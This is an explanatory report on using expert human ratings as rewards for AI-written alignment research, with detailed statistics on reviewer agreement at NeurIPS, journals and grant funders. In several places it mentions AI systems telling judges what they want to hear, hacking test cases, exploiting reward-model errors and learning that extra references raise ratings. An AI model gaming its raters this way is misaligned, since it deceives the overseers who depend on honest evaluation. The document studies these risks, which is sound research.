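# Expert Human Ratings as a Reward for AI-Produced Alignment Research

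## What does it mean to train an AI alignment researcher on expert ratings?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. In January 2026 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of model transcripts. Tests and benchmarks can check some of this work, but they can't settle whether a research idea was worth pursuing or whether an argument about future AI systems holds. One proposal is to train the AI on expert ratings of such work, which are experienced researchers' assessments given as scores, comparisons or written feedback.

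The plan dates from before AI systems could do much of the work. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described a future in which AI systems would conduct alignment research and human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing it. This relied on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. OpenAI had some evidence that AI help makes evaluation easier. When one of its models wrote critical comments on summaries, people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws. But a summary is much easier to check than a research project. The plan also gave finding every flaw in a scientific paper as an example of a task that would become too hard for humans to judge, and said that AI systems might then tell the judges what they wanted to hear.

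### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In programming, a computer can calculate the reward, for instance by running unit tests, but for much of research the reward has to come from someone's opinion.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, built a small version of the loop that covered only experiment plans. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to read a research proposal from one of two fellowship programmes and write a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. The plan has to specify models, data and measures precisely enough that an engineer could carry it out without further decisions, in roughly a week, on a budget of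 $30,000 a month.

The expert then reads the plan, writes a detailed report on its strengths and weaknesses, and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 0 is for a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 for the work of a median alignment researcher, and 100 for that of a world-class one. Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Haiku, in place of human experts. Their experiment therefore tests the training loop itself, but not how far human experts would agree on the score.

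The most direct method is to use each expert score as the reward. When Ye and Benton did this with Opus in place of the experts, the average score rose by 18 points, but training took about 100,000 scored samples. A few dozen senior researchers could not read that many plans, so the alternative is to train a reward model to predict the ratings experts would give and have it score the outputs they don't have time to read. Ye and Benton's most successful reward model was a version of Haiku trained on plans paired with Opus's reports and scores. It was trained to reproduce the whole assessment, writing the criticism before the score.

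The reward model then replaces the expert. Haiku writes eight plans for the same proposal, the reward model scores all eight, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If the average is 50 and one plan gets 62, that plan has an advantage of +12, and the update makes Haiku a little more likely to write plans like it. The update also makes Haiku less likely to write plans like one that scored 41. Only differences within the group matter, so scoring every plan ten points too low or too high would not change the update.

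Ye and Benton also work out what such an update should do to the score that the real expert would give. To a first approximation,

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R × A]

where J is the expert's average score for the model's plans, R the expert's score for one plan, A the advantage that the reward model assigns to that plan, E the average over proposals and plans, and η the size of the step. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the product comes out positive when the plans that the reward model favours are, on the whole, the ones that the expert favours too. The formula turned out to be too hopeful. In a parallel experiment on short stories it predicted gains even while the expert's score was falling, possibly because faults such as incoherence or excessive length set in suddenly.

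Such falls are a constant risk because a reward model imitates the expert imperfectly, and long training pushes the plans towards its errors. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the experts' own rating starts to fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. When Ye and Benton used an untrained copy of the model as the judge, over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. Their remedy is to pause training, have the expert rate a batch of the latest plans, retrain the reward model on those ratings and then continue. This takes far fewer expert ratings than having the expert score every plan.

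Human experts would bring complications that a single Opus judge does not. Several people would rate the same plan, and people use scales differently, so one researcher may give a 50 where another gives a 65. Calibration corrects for this, for example by raising a harsh rater's scores. The subtraction already removes the harshness if that rater scores all eight plans in a group, but if raters split the group, a plan may owe its advantage to a lenient rater. An aggregation rule, the simplest being the mean, turns several people's ratings of one plan into one number or ranking.

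### Reliability and validity

Whether expert ratings are worth training on depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same work agree. Validity is how well ratings track what they should measure, such as correctness or usefulness.

Expert ratings are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Raters who err at random are unreliable, which slows training, but their errors tend to cancel over many plans. Raters who share a mistaken preference, say for a fashionable method, will agree with one another, and training then teaches the model to satisfy that preference. Their ratings are reliable without being valid, like the readings of two good thermometers above the same radiator, which agree with each other but are both wrong about the temperature of the room.

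Even a single judge varies. In Ye and Benton's short-story experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same work repeatedly and its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Between two raters the simplest measure is the share of works on which they agree, but this flatters them, since two people who guess will sometimes give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

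Here p_o is the share of works on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two researchers each sort 100 plans into "run" and "drop", each approves 80, and they make the same decision on 80 of the 100. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the plans, so kappa is only 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. For numerical scores the usual counterpart is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works rather than between the raters.

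Alignment researchers can initially agree very little about which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten of them score 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, and checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others. At first it matched 53% of the time, a kappa of 0.06 if chance agreement is one half. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, their strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.36, though on only 65 comparisons. Both figures measure only reliability, so the proposals the researchers agreed on may or may not have been the good ones.

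### Why alignment research leans on judgement

Researchers who want to automate alignment work can avoid these difficulties by picking problems that do not need a judge. In an earlier 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, Anthropic called the problem well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success. Leike wrote on X about the same project that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste, a sense of which questions and results deserve the effort. A crisp task here has a clear criterion of success that a program or a measurement can apply, whereas a fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

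By August 2026, automated researchers could make progress on alignment failures that have a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. On seven of them, the agents beat the best ideas of human researchers, who had no chance to iterate. The study measured success with safety benchmarks rather than expert opinion. The method has no score to improve for failures too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, a gap that Anthropic acknowledges in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

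Leike is fairly relaxed about the gap. He calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. But he thinks researchers have already made several areas measurable, including the behaviour of production models, which AI auditors now probe for misconduct. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric and refining it until it is hard to game. He says decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of the time that alignment research needs. If he is right, expert ratings matter for only a small part of the work. That part can still affect the value of the rest, however, because a poor choice of direction at the start can waste substantial time and resources, as Baig and colleagues point out.

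In other fields, work that is hard to judge directly usually gets tested in the end. A document on company culture may eventually affect profits, and an idea for making AI more capable eventually improves benchmark results or fails to. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that alignment may have no safe test like these, because the decisive experiment would be to deploy a misaligned AI far more capable than people and watch what it does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that when bad evaluation spoils capabilities research, a training run fails and the developers try again, but a critical flaw in a safety case, the argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe, may leave no second try.

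The argument is weaker for today's models. Developers do learn from the misbehaviour of systems they have released, and OpenAI's 2022 plan relied on paying customers for that feedback. Leike lists problems with earlier models, including one that tended to hack its test cases, and reports that later models did much better in Anthropic's audits. He also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

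### What experts can rate

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines where the work came from. A reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can consider the professors' reputation and the peer review. Most people do some of each. An expert who rates a model's plan during training sees little besides the plan. When the same expert reads a colleague's plan, they also have reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. That assumption is harder to justify for a model whose training rewards high scores, so a rating of 70 is weaker evidence that the plan is good when the plan comes from the model than when it comes from the colleague.

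Experts can rate research ideas, experiment plans, finished papers, conceptual arguments and safety assessments. How hard each is to rate depends largely on what evidence, other than another opinion, could show the rating to be wrong. An empirical paper comes with data, and other researchers can repeat the experiment or test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. A plan has no results yet, but someone could run the experiment. An idea is further from any result, and a disappointing outcome may be due to poor execution. Baig and colleagues measured low agreement on proposals for empirical research, which are well short of the hardest material to rate.

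Conceptual arguments are harder to evaluate. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that evaluators cannot check by experiment or formal proof when they judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Examples include theories of what an agent is and accounts of how a future AI might come to deceive its developers. Einstein's relativity was conceptual but does not count, because others could verify its predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith notes that people in philosophy often agree on which work is good while disagreeing on the answers, and he finds even that much disagreement a reason for pessimism. Alignment researchers disagree more deeply, since some hold that conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others that it is basically irrelevant. They form schools, groups that share assumptions about which problems matter and which methods could solve them.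 Anyone who plans to train an AI to the level of the top experts therefore has to address Carlsmith's question of who decides which experts those are.

Safety assessments are probably the hardest research to rate. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) take the goal of an automated alignment programme to be one overall assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming, that is, not secretly working against its developers. They want this estimate to be calibrated in the forecaster's sense, so that events given a 90% chance happen nine times in ten. The assessment draws on many separate studies, some of them fuzzy tasks on which they expect human judgement to be systematically wrong and not merely divided. They argue that even if every study were correct, the AI could still combine them into an overconfident estimate.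 An expert who rates such an assessment has to judge both the studies and how they are combined, before anyone has seen how the system behaves.

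## How much does a conference decision depend on who reviews the paper?

Ten researchers scoring 135 proposals is a small sample. Machine learning conferences provide much more evidence on how closely experts agree about research. The most direct evidence comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading venues. Volunteer researchers review each paper, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees and compared their decisions.

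### The 2014 experiment

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers at random into two committees. They split the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each committee put all 170 papers through the whole process, and each paper's authors replied separately to the two sets of reviews. Four papers dropped out. Of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22, neither accepted 101, and they disagreed on 43.

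The committees therefore disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. To judge that figure, it helps to know how often two committees would disagree if they drew lots. The first committee accepted 43 papers (by coincidence, also the number of disagreements) and the second accepted 44. If each had picked that many at random, the share of papers on which they would be expected to agree is

p_e = (43 × 44 + 123 × 122) / 166² ≈ 0.613

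They would disagree on the remaining 38.7%, or about 64 papers. The real committees agreed on 123 papers, a share of 0.741, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

In other words, the committees avoided about a third of the disagreements that drawing lots would have produced.

Most of the public discussion was about a different number from the same results, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected. The second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers that the first accepted, and the first rejected 22 of the 44 that the second accepted. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again with different people.

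This is compatible with 26% disagreement because the committees mostly agreed on what to reject, and those papers are on neither list of accepted papers. If d is the share of all papers on which the committees disagree, and a is the average share that they accept, then

share of accepted papers lost on a rerun = d / 2a

The 2 is there because the disagreements are split between the two committees' lists of accepted papers. In 2014 both d and a were about 26%, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had chosen papers at random, they would have rejected about three quarters. The estimate is rough because the two committees made only 87 acceptances between them. Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again in a rerun between 38% and 64%.

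### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014, and researchers commonly complained that its decisions had become noisier. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the 2014 experiment, run by the 2021 program chairs. They picked 10% of the papers at random and made a copy of each. For each pair they recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between the copies. The committees didn't know about the second copy, but the authors did. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

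The committees accepted 206 papers in one set and 195 in the other, with 99 in common. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions, which makes kappa about 0.34. A rerun would have rejected 50.6% of the accepted papers and accepted 14.9% of the rejected ones, compared with 17.5% of the rejected ones in 2014. The organisers found no evidence that the conference's growth had made the process more or less noisy.

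The 23.0% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements, though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves these papers out and gets 26.6%, which lowers kappa to about 0.31. Authors were most likely to withdraw when both copies were heading for rejection, so both committees would have rejected many of these papers, and the best figure is probably between 23.0% and 26.6%. The 50.6% stays the same either way, because no committee accepted a withdrawn paper. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy, which may have skewed the results a little, although only two of those papers were accepted.

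### Why a more selective conference would be more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out how the two committees' decisions would have compared if NeurIPS had accepted fewer or more papers. They could do this because the committees had picked a few papers as orals and spotlights, the conference's two higher distinctions, and the area chairs had marked which of their other decisions could go up or down a level.

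| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree on | Accepted papers lost on a rerun | Lost if drawn by lot | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
| Without the weakest posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| With the strongest rejects | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

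Disagreement falls as the conference becomes more selective, but only because there are fewer accepted papers to disagree about. For orals and spotlights, one set of committees chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with 3 in common. That is 48 disagreements among 882 papers, or 5.4% (the paper gives 5.8%, which doesn't match its own counts). Choosing the same numbers of papers at random would have produced almost as few disagreements. The last column corrects for chance and is nearly the same as kappa, which drops from about 0.35 for the actual decisions to about 0.08 for the most selective ones. In an earlier blog post, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the organisers concluded that a much more selective conference would be much more arbitrary, but that a less selective one might not be appreciably less arbitrary.

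Part of the explanation is statistical. A paper's score depends partly on qualities that any reviewer would see and partly on which reviewers it happened to get. A paper with a very high score probably had both strong qualities and favorable reviewers, but only the qualities will carry over to a second committee. In 2014 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, a paper that one committee puts 1 standard deviation above the average will, on average, be about 0.55 standard deviations above it with the other committee. A paper at 2 standard deviations will be at about 1.1, so it falls by 0.9 instead of 0.45.

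A paper that one committee only just accepts will tend to fall below the bar with a second committee, and the higher the bar, the further below it the paper will tend to fall. If both committees accept their top 25%, the paper has about a 36% chance of getting in with the second. If both accept only their top 3%, the chance is about 16%.

The way chairs chose the top papers also contributed. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates from the 2021 data that choosing the top papers by average reviewer score alone would have repeated about 25% of them, compared with 11% for the chairs' actual choices. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than scoring them, since chairs also considered factors such as how broadly interesting a paper was. A reward based on scores would avoid this extra noise but would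 still have the statistical problem.

More reviews would make decisions depend less on who reviews the paper, but would require more reviewing work. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simulation to the two NeurIPS experiments. In it, a paper whose true rank is between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance with three reviews and a 90% chance with eight. "True" rank here reflects only the quality that reviewers' judgements have in common.

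Accepting more papers is less likely to help. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (2015), a reanalysis of the 2014 data, models committees as agreeing on a pool of acceptable papers and then choosing among them by weighted coin toss. It estimates the pool at 56% of submissions and suggests that accepting all of it would remove nearly all the arbitrariness. The 2021 results don't fit this model well. To explain a 50.6% loss at the actual acceptance rate, the pool would have to contain about 46% of submissions. Accepting 34.4% should then have cut the loss to about 25%, but it only fell to 42.7%.

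Selectivity matters for training because many training methods reward only the best outputs. A method that keeps only the best of eight experiment plans has an acceptance rate of 12.5%, well below that of NeurIPS, so luck would account for more of what it rewards. Ye and Benton's loop uses all eight scores, so it has no cutoff. But the plan with the highest score is still reinforced most strongly, and on average luck inflates its score the most.

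Reviewers also disagree about which papers have rare but serious problems. In 2021 reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. People who check AI-written research for a rare but serious fault might agree just as rarely on which papers have it.

### Why the committees differed

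The 2021 organisers showed the area chairs of the 203 disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked them what had happened. They got answers about 99 papers, but heard from both committees' chairs on only 18. In 48% of the responses, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The organisers note that the chairs who answered may have been the more diligent ones.

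Borderline papers also appear in the written comments as a cause of disagreement, along with two other causes. Some committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how much its limitations mattered. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

The causes of disagreement would affect a reward differently. Random variation on borderline work does little harm, because it hardly matters which of two nearly equal plans scores higher. If reviewers value different things, the reward depends on whom the developers ask. A missed flaw is worse, because the model gets a reward for work that is wrong. When two committees reviewed the same paper, the conference accepted it if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. The conference rejected four papers because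 of such flaws, including one that a committee had wanted to make a spotlight.

Agreement within a committee gives little assurance that another committee would reach the same decision. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A developer who consulted only one of them would have seen no disagreement.

A survey of authors at the same conference suggests that haste alone does not explain why reviewers disagree. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers who ran it, summarises the results in Communications of the ACM. Authors with several submissions ranked them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors had ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about as often.

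Co-authors agree on two pairs in three, and guessing would give agreement on half, so their kappa is about 0.33, the same as that of the 2014 committees. They agree about as often as the alignment researchers in Baig and colleagues' study did on their strongly confident preferences after discussion (68%), and much more often than those researchers did at first (53%). Shah takes such disagreement as a sign that paper quality may have no objective right answer. That is plausible for the value of a contribution, which the survey asked about, but it doesn't follow for whether a proof is correct.

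Authors also greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. Their median estimate was 70%, even though they knew that recent acceptance rates had been about 21%. The actual rate was 25.8%.

### Conferences in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS does not seem to have repeated the experiment since 2021, and ICML and ICLR, the other two large machine learning conferences, do not appear to have run one. Huang, writing in October 2026, calls the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements. The conferences have changed a lot since then. Arbuzov and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS have more than tripled since 2021, to 30,709 in 2026, and reviewers now have AI systems to help them.

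ICML ran a randomised experiment in 2026, but it tested rules on reviewers' use of AI language models, and no paper went to two full committees. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) compared reviewers who were not allowed to use the models with reviewers who could use them for limited help. The rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0% and 26.5% respectively, but 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway.

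During the reviewing for ICLR 2026, a malicious user exploited a weakness in the reviewing website and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. The organisers reset the scores to what they had been before the authors' replies and gave each paper a new area chair. ICLR (2026) reports that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years. This is reassuring about these measures, but it can't show whether different reviewers would have chosen the same papers.

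Huang's simulation is the closest thing to a recent measurement. He used public ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much of a score comes from the paper and how much from the reviewer, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. This is probably an underestimate. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9%, but the real figure was 26.6%. The test also couldn't rule out that reviewers were about twice as noisy as he had estimated.

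### From conference papers to AI-written research

The kappa of 0.33 measures agreement between whole committees, each with at least three reviewers and an area chair, after the reviewers had seen one another's opinions. A single researcher who rates a plan alone would be less reliable. Huang uses the correlation between the 2021 committees' scores to calculate a reliability of 0.26 to 0.32 for one reviewer, where 1 would mean that reviewers always agree. Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores gives a higher estimate, with about half of the variation coming from the paper.

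Agreement also depends on how different the works are. Conference submissions range from trivial to outstanding, and the committees agreed mostly on what to reject. Eight plans that one model writes for the same proposal are likely to be much more alike, so equally careful raters would agree less on how to rank them. Unlike most conference papers, a plan also has no results for a rater to check.

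In other ways, reviewer disagreement does less harm to a reward than to a conference decision. A small difference in scores can decide whether a paper gets in, but it would only slightly change a reward. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded cases that the area chairs had marked as able to go either way, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. A single unlucky rating also matters less in training, which draws on thousands of ratings, than a single unlucky decision does to an author, who gets only one per submission.

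Neither experiment could detect errors that both committees share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI models disagreed less than the human committees of 2014 and 2021, but shared errors could also reduce disagreement. People who write conference papers can try to please reviewers too, but they get only a few decisions a year to learn from. A model trained on ratings from the reference-counting committees would get thousands of chances to learn that adding references raises its ratings.

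## Do journal referees, grant panels and judges of research ideas agree any better?

Machine learning conferences review thousands of papers against a fixed deadline, so their reviewers might agree less than experts who work under less pressure. Journals and research funders have decades of figures on reviewer agreement, and a few recent studies have measured agreement on research ideas, which are the closest match to what an AI system would submit for rating. The comparison uses the reliability of a single reviewer, which Huang estimated at 0.26 to 0.32 for NeurIPS 2021.

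### Journal referees

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, of how closely referees agree about the same manuscript. The average reliability was 0.34 in studies that reported an ICC or a correlation, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts. In studies that reported Cohen's kappa, the average was 0.17.

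The average of 0.34 is probably too high, because it comes from a method that gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones. When Bornmann and colleagues used a method that gives large studies most of the weight, the average fell to 0.23. Larger studies reported lower agreement, as one would expect if researchers with few manuscripts tended to publish only when they found high agreement. Studies that didn't describe the referees' rating scale reported higher agreement. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that a study reporting high agreement is less credible than one reporting low agreement.

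Part of the gap between the ICC and kappa figures may arise because basic kappa counts "accept" against "minor revision" as just as much of a disagreement as "accept" against "reject", while the ICC takes into account how far apart the scores are. For this reason, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, treats basic kappa as the wrong statistic for ordered scales.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, found that referees agreed substantially on what to accept but not on what to reject. It also argues that kappa makes referees look less reliable than they are, and recommends other statistics. Suppose two referees each reject 10 of 100 manuscripts, but only 2 of them are the same. They agree on 84 manuscripts, but they would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

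The low kappa is the better guide for a reward, because these two referees hardly agree on which manuscripts are bad. An editor may reasonably care more about the 84%.

### Grant reviewers

Grant applications resemble AI-written research proposals more than finished papers do, because reviewers have to judge work that hasn't been done yet. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews they collected from four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7 between 2013 and 2024. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Applications received an average of 3.5 to 4.7 reviews, and combining their scores raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common minimum, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

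Agreement is similar at other funders. Hesselberg and colleagues cite single-reviewer ICCs of 0.17 to 0.37 from an early study of the US National Science Foundation, and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, where Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*. A review by Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, lists 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 for medical research. It also includes two studies with higher agreement. One reported 0.80 for individual reviewers, but that figure is probably not comparable with the others because the study used a more complex model of the review process.

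Little of the disagreement comes from some reviewers being harsher than others. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted scores for each reviewer's harshness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. For example, one reviewer might think a method is too risky while another thinks it is the best part of the proposal. If alignment researchers disagree in the same way, calibration will not make their ratings much more consistent.

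Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more, but reviewers the funders chose for their subject knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. Specialists may notice more points that experts can reasonably dispute, or they may get the most complex applications. Reviewers with greater responsibility for an application, who are expected to study it more closely, disagreed roughly 6% less. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the causes of these differences are unclear.

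### How a narrow range of quality lowers agreement

Some studies of grant review have found no agreement at all. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes seven earlier studies with ICCs from 0.00 to 0.50, even for the average of several reviewers. But several of those studies included only the better applications, such as the top 18%. When the researchers who compiled these figures analysed the full range of applications from two other sources, they got ICCs of around 0.6.

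The reason lies in how the ICC works:

ICC = V_w / (V_w + V_r)

V_w is the variance between works and V_r is the variance between raters' scores for the same work. If the works are more alike, V_w falls and the ICC falls with it, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose two reviewers always differ by 20 points:

| Proposal | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
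| 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 6 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 7 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

For all eight proposals, V_r is 200 and V_w is 500, so the ICC is 500/700, or 0.71. If a study includes only the best four, the reviewers still differ by 20 points on each, so V_r is still 200, but V_w falls to about 67 and the ICC falls to 0.25. With only the best two, the reviewers disagree about which is better, and the estimated ICC is below zero.

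The Norwegian data contain a real case. Reviewers at one of the four funders, the Foundation Dam, disagreed least, with scores that were on average 0.54 points from the mean for the application. Yet Dam had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its scores had the narrowest spread. At the Kavli Trust, the average distance was 1.00 points, but the scores were spread about twice as widely and the ICC was 0.26. (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures are less certain.)

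This also helps to explain a seemingly contrary result. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found high agreement among reviewers of applications to a competitive European research scheme, and suggested that this was partly because the applications were of high quality. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the study measured agreement by the distance between scores. When most applications are good and get similar scores, that distance tends to be small, but the similarity lowers the ICC.

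Agreement can also depend on where a funder sets the cutoff. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* used a scale on which 1 is the best score and treated anything better than 2 as fundable. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores were further apart on the weaker applications, but a 3 and a 4 both mean rejection, while a 1 and a 2 fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Similarly, NeurIPS committees agreed mostly on what to reject.

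### Rating the outputs of one model

Range restriction is a good defence of grant reviewers, since a low ICC among strong applications doesn't mean they were careless. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to train an AI on expert ratings, because the eight plans that one model writes for the same proposal in Ye and Benton's loop probably differ far less than a funder's applications or conference papers do.

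Suppose that experts vary as much as the two reviewers in the table, so V_r is 200, but that the plans differ in quality with a standard deviation of only 5 points. V_w is then 25 and the ICC is 25/225, or about 0.11. It is easier to see what this means by working out how often two raters would prefer the same plan. If quality and rating errors both follow bell curves, the probability is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(ICC)/π

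An ICC of 0.34, the higher of the two journal averages, gives 61%. An ICC of 0.11 gives 53% to 54%, barely better than chance.

The alignment researchers in Baig and colleagues' study initially agreed on 53% of comparisons between AI-written proposals. Agreement could be that low because the proposals were similar in quality or because the researchers wanted different things from a proposal, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. More ratings would help in the first case, but in the second they would only give a more precise average of conflicting preferences.

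Developers could raise the ICC by asking experts to rate some deliberately poor plans as well. This might help a reward model learn to recognise bad work, but the experts would be no better at choosing between two good plans. A falling ICC during training also doesn't prove that the raters are getting worse, because the model may be writing plans that are more alike.

Rating the worse of two nearly equal plans higher does little harm in a single update. But training improves a model through many small steps, and if the scores don't reflect small differences in quality, each step needs more ratings.

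### Judges of research ideas

The studies closest to the alignment case asked experts to rate research ideas, some or all of them written by AI. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea, and an AI system generated ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers, including some who had written ideas, reviewed them without knowing which were AI-generated. They wrote 298 reviews, scoring ideas from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

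Si and colleagues tried to remove sources of disagreement unrelated to the ideas. All ideas followed the same template, a language model rewrote them in the same style, and the review form defined the points on each scale. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) later had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

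Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, used the 2024 scores to estimate how closely the reviewers agreed. They took 98 proposals, half of them by AI, with 228 ratings in total. Most had two ratings and nearly all the others had three. They randomly split each proposal's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and calculated the correlation between the halves across all proposals. Over 2,000 random splits, the average correlation for novelty was 0.262.

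Each half contains only about half of the ratings, so this figure understates the reliability of the full set. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with the Spearman–Brown formula:

2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) ≈ 0.415

The 95% interval runs from 0.113 to 0.605, so reliability could be anywhere from very poor to fairly good. The figure also applies only to novelty ratings averaged over two or three reviewers. The uncorrected 0.262 is a better estimate for a single reviewer, and it is well within the range for grant reviewers.

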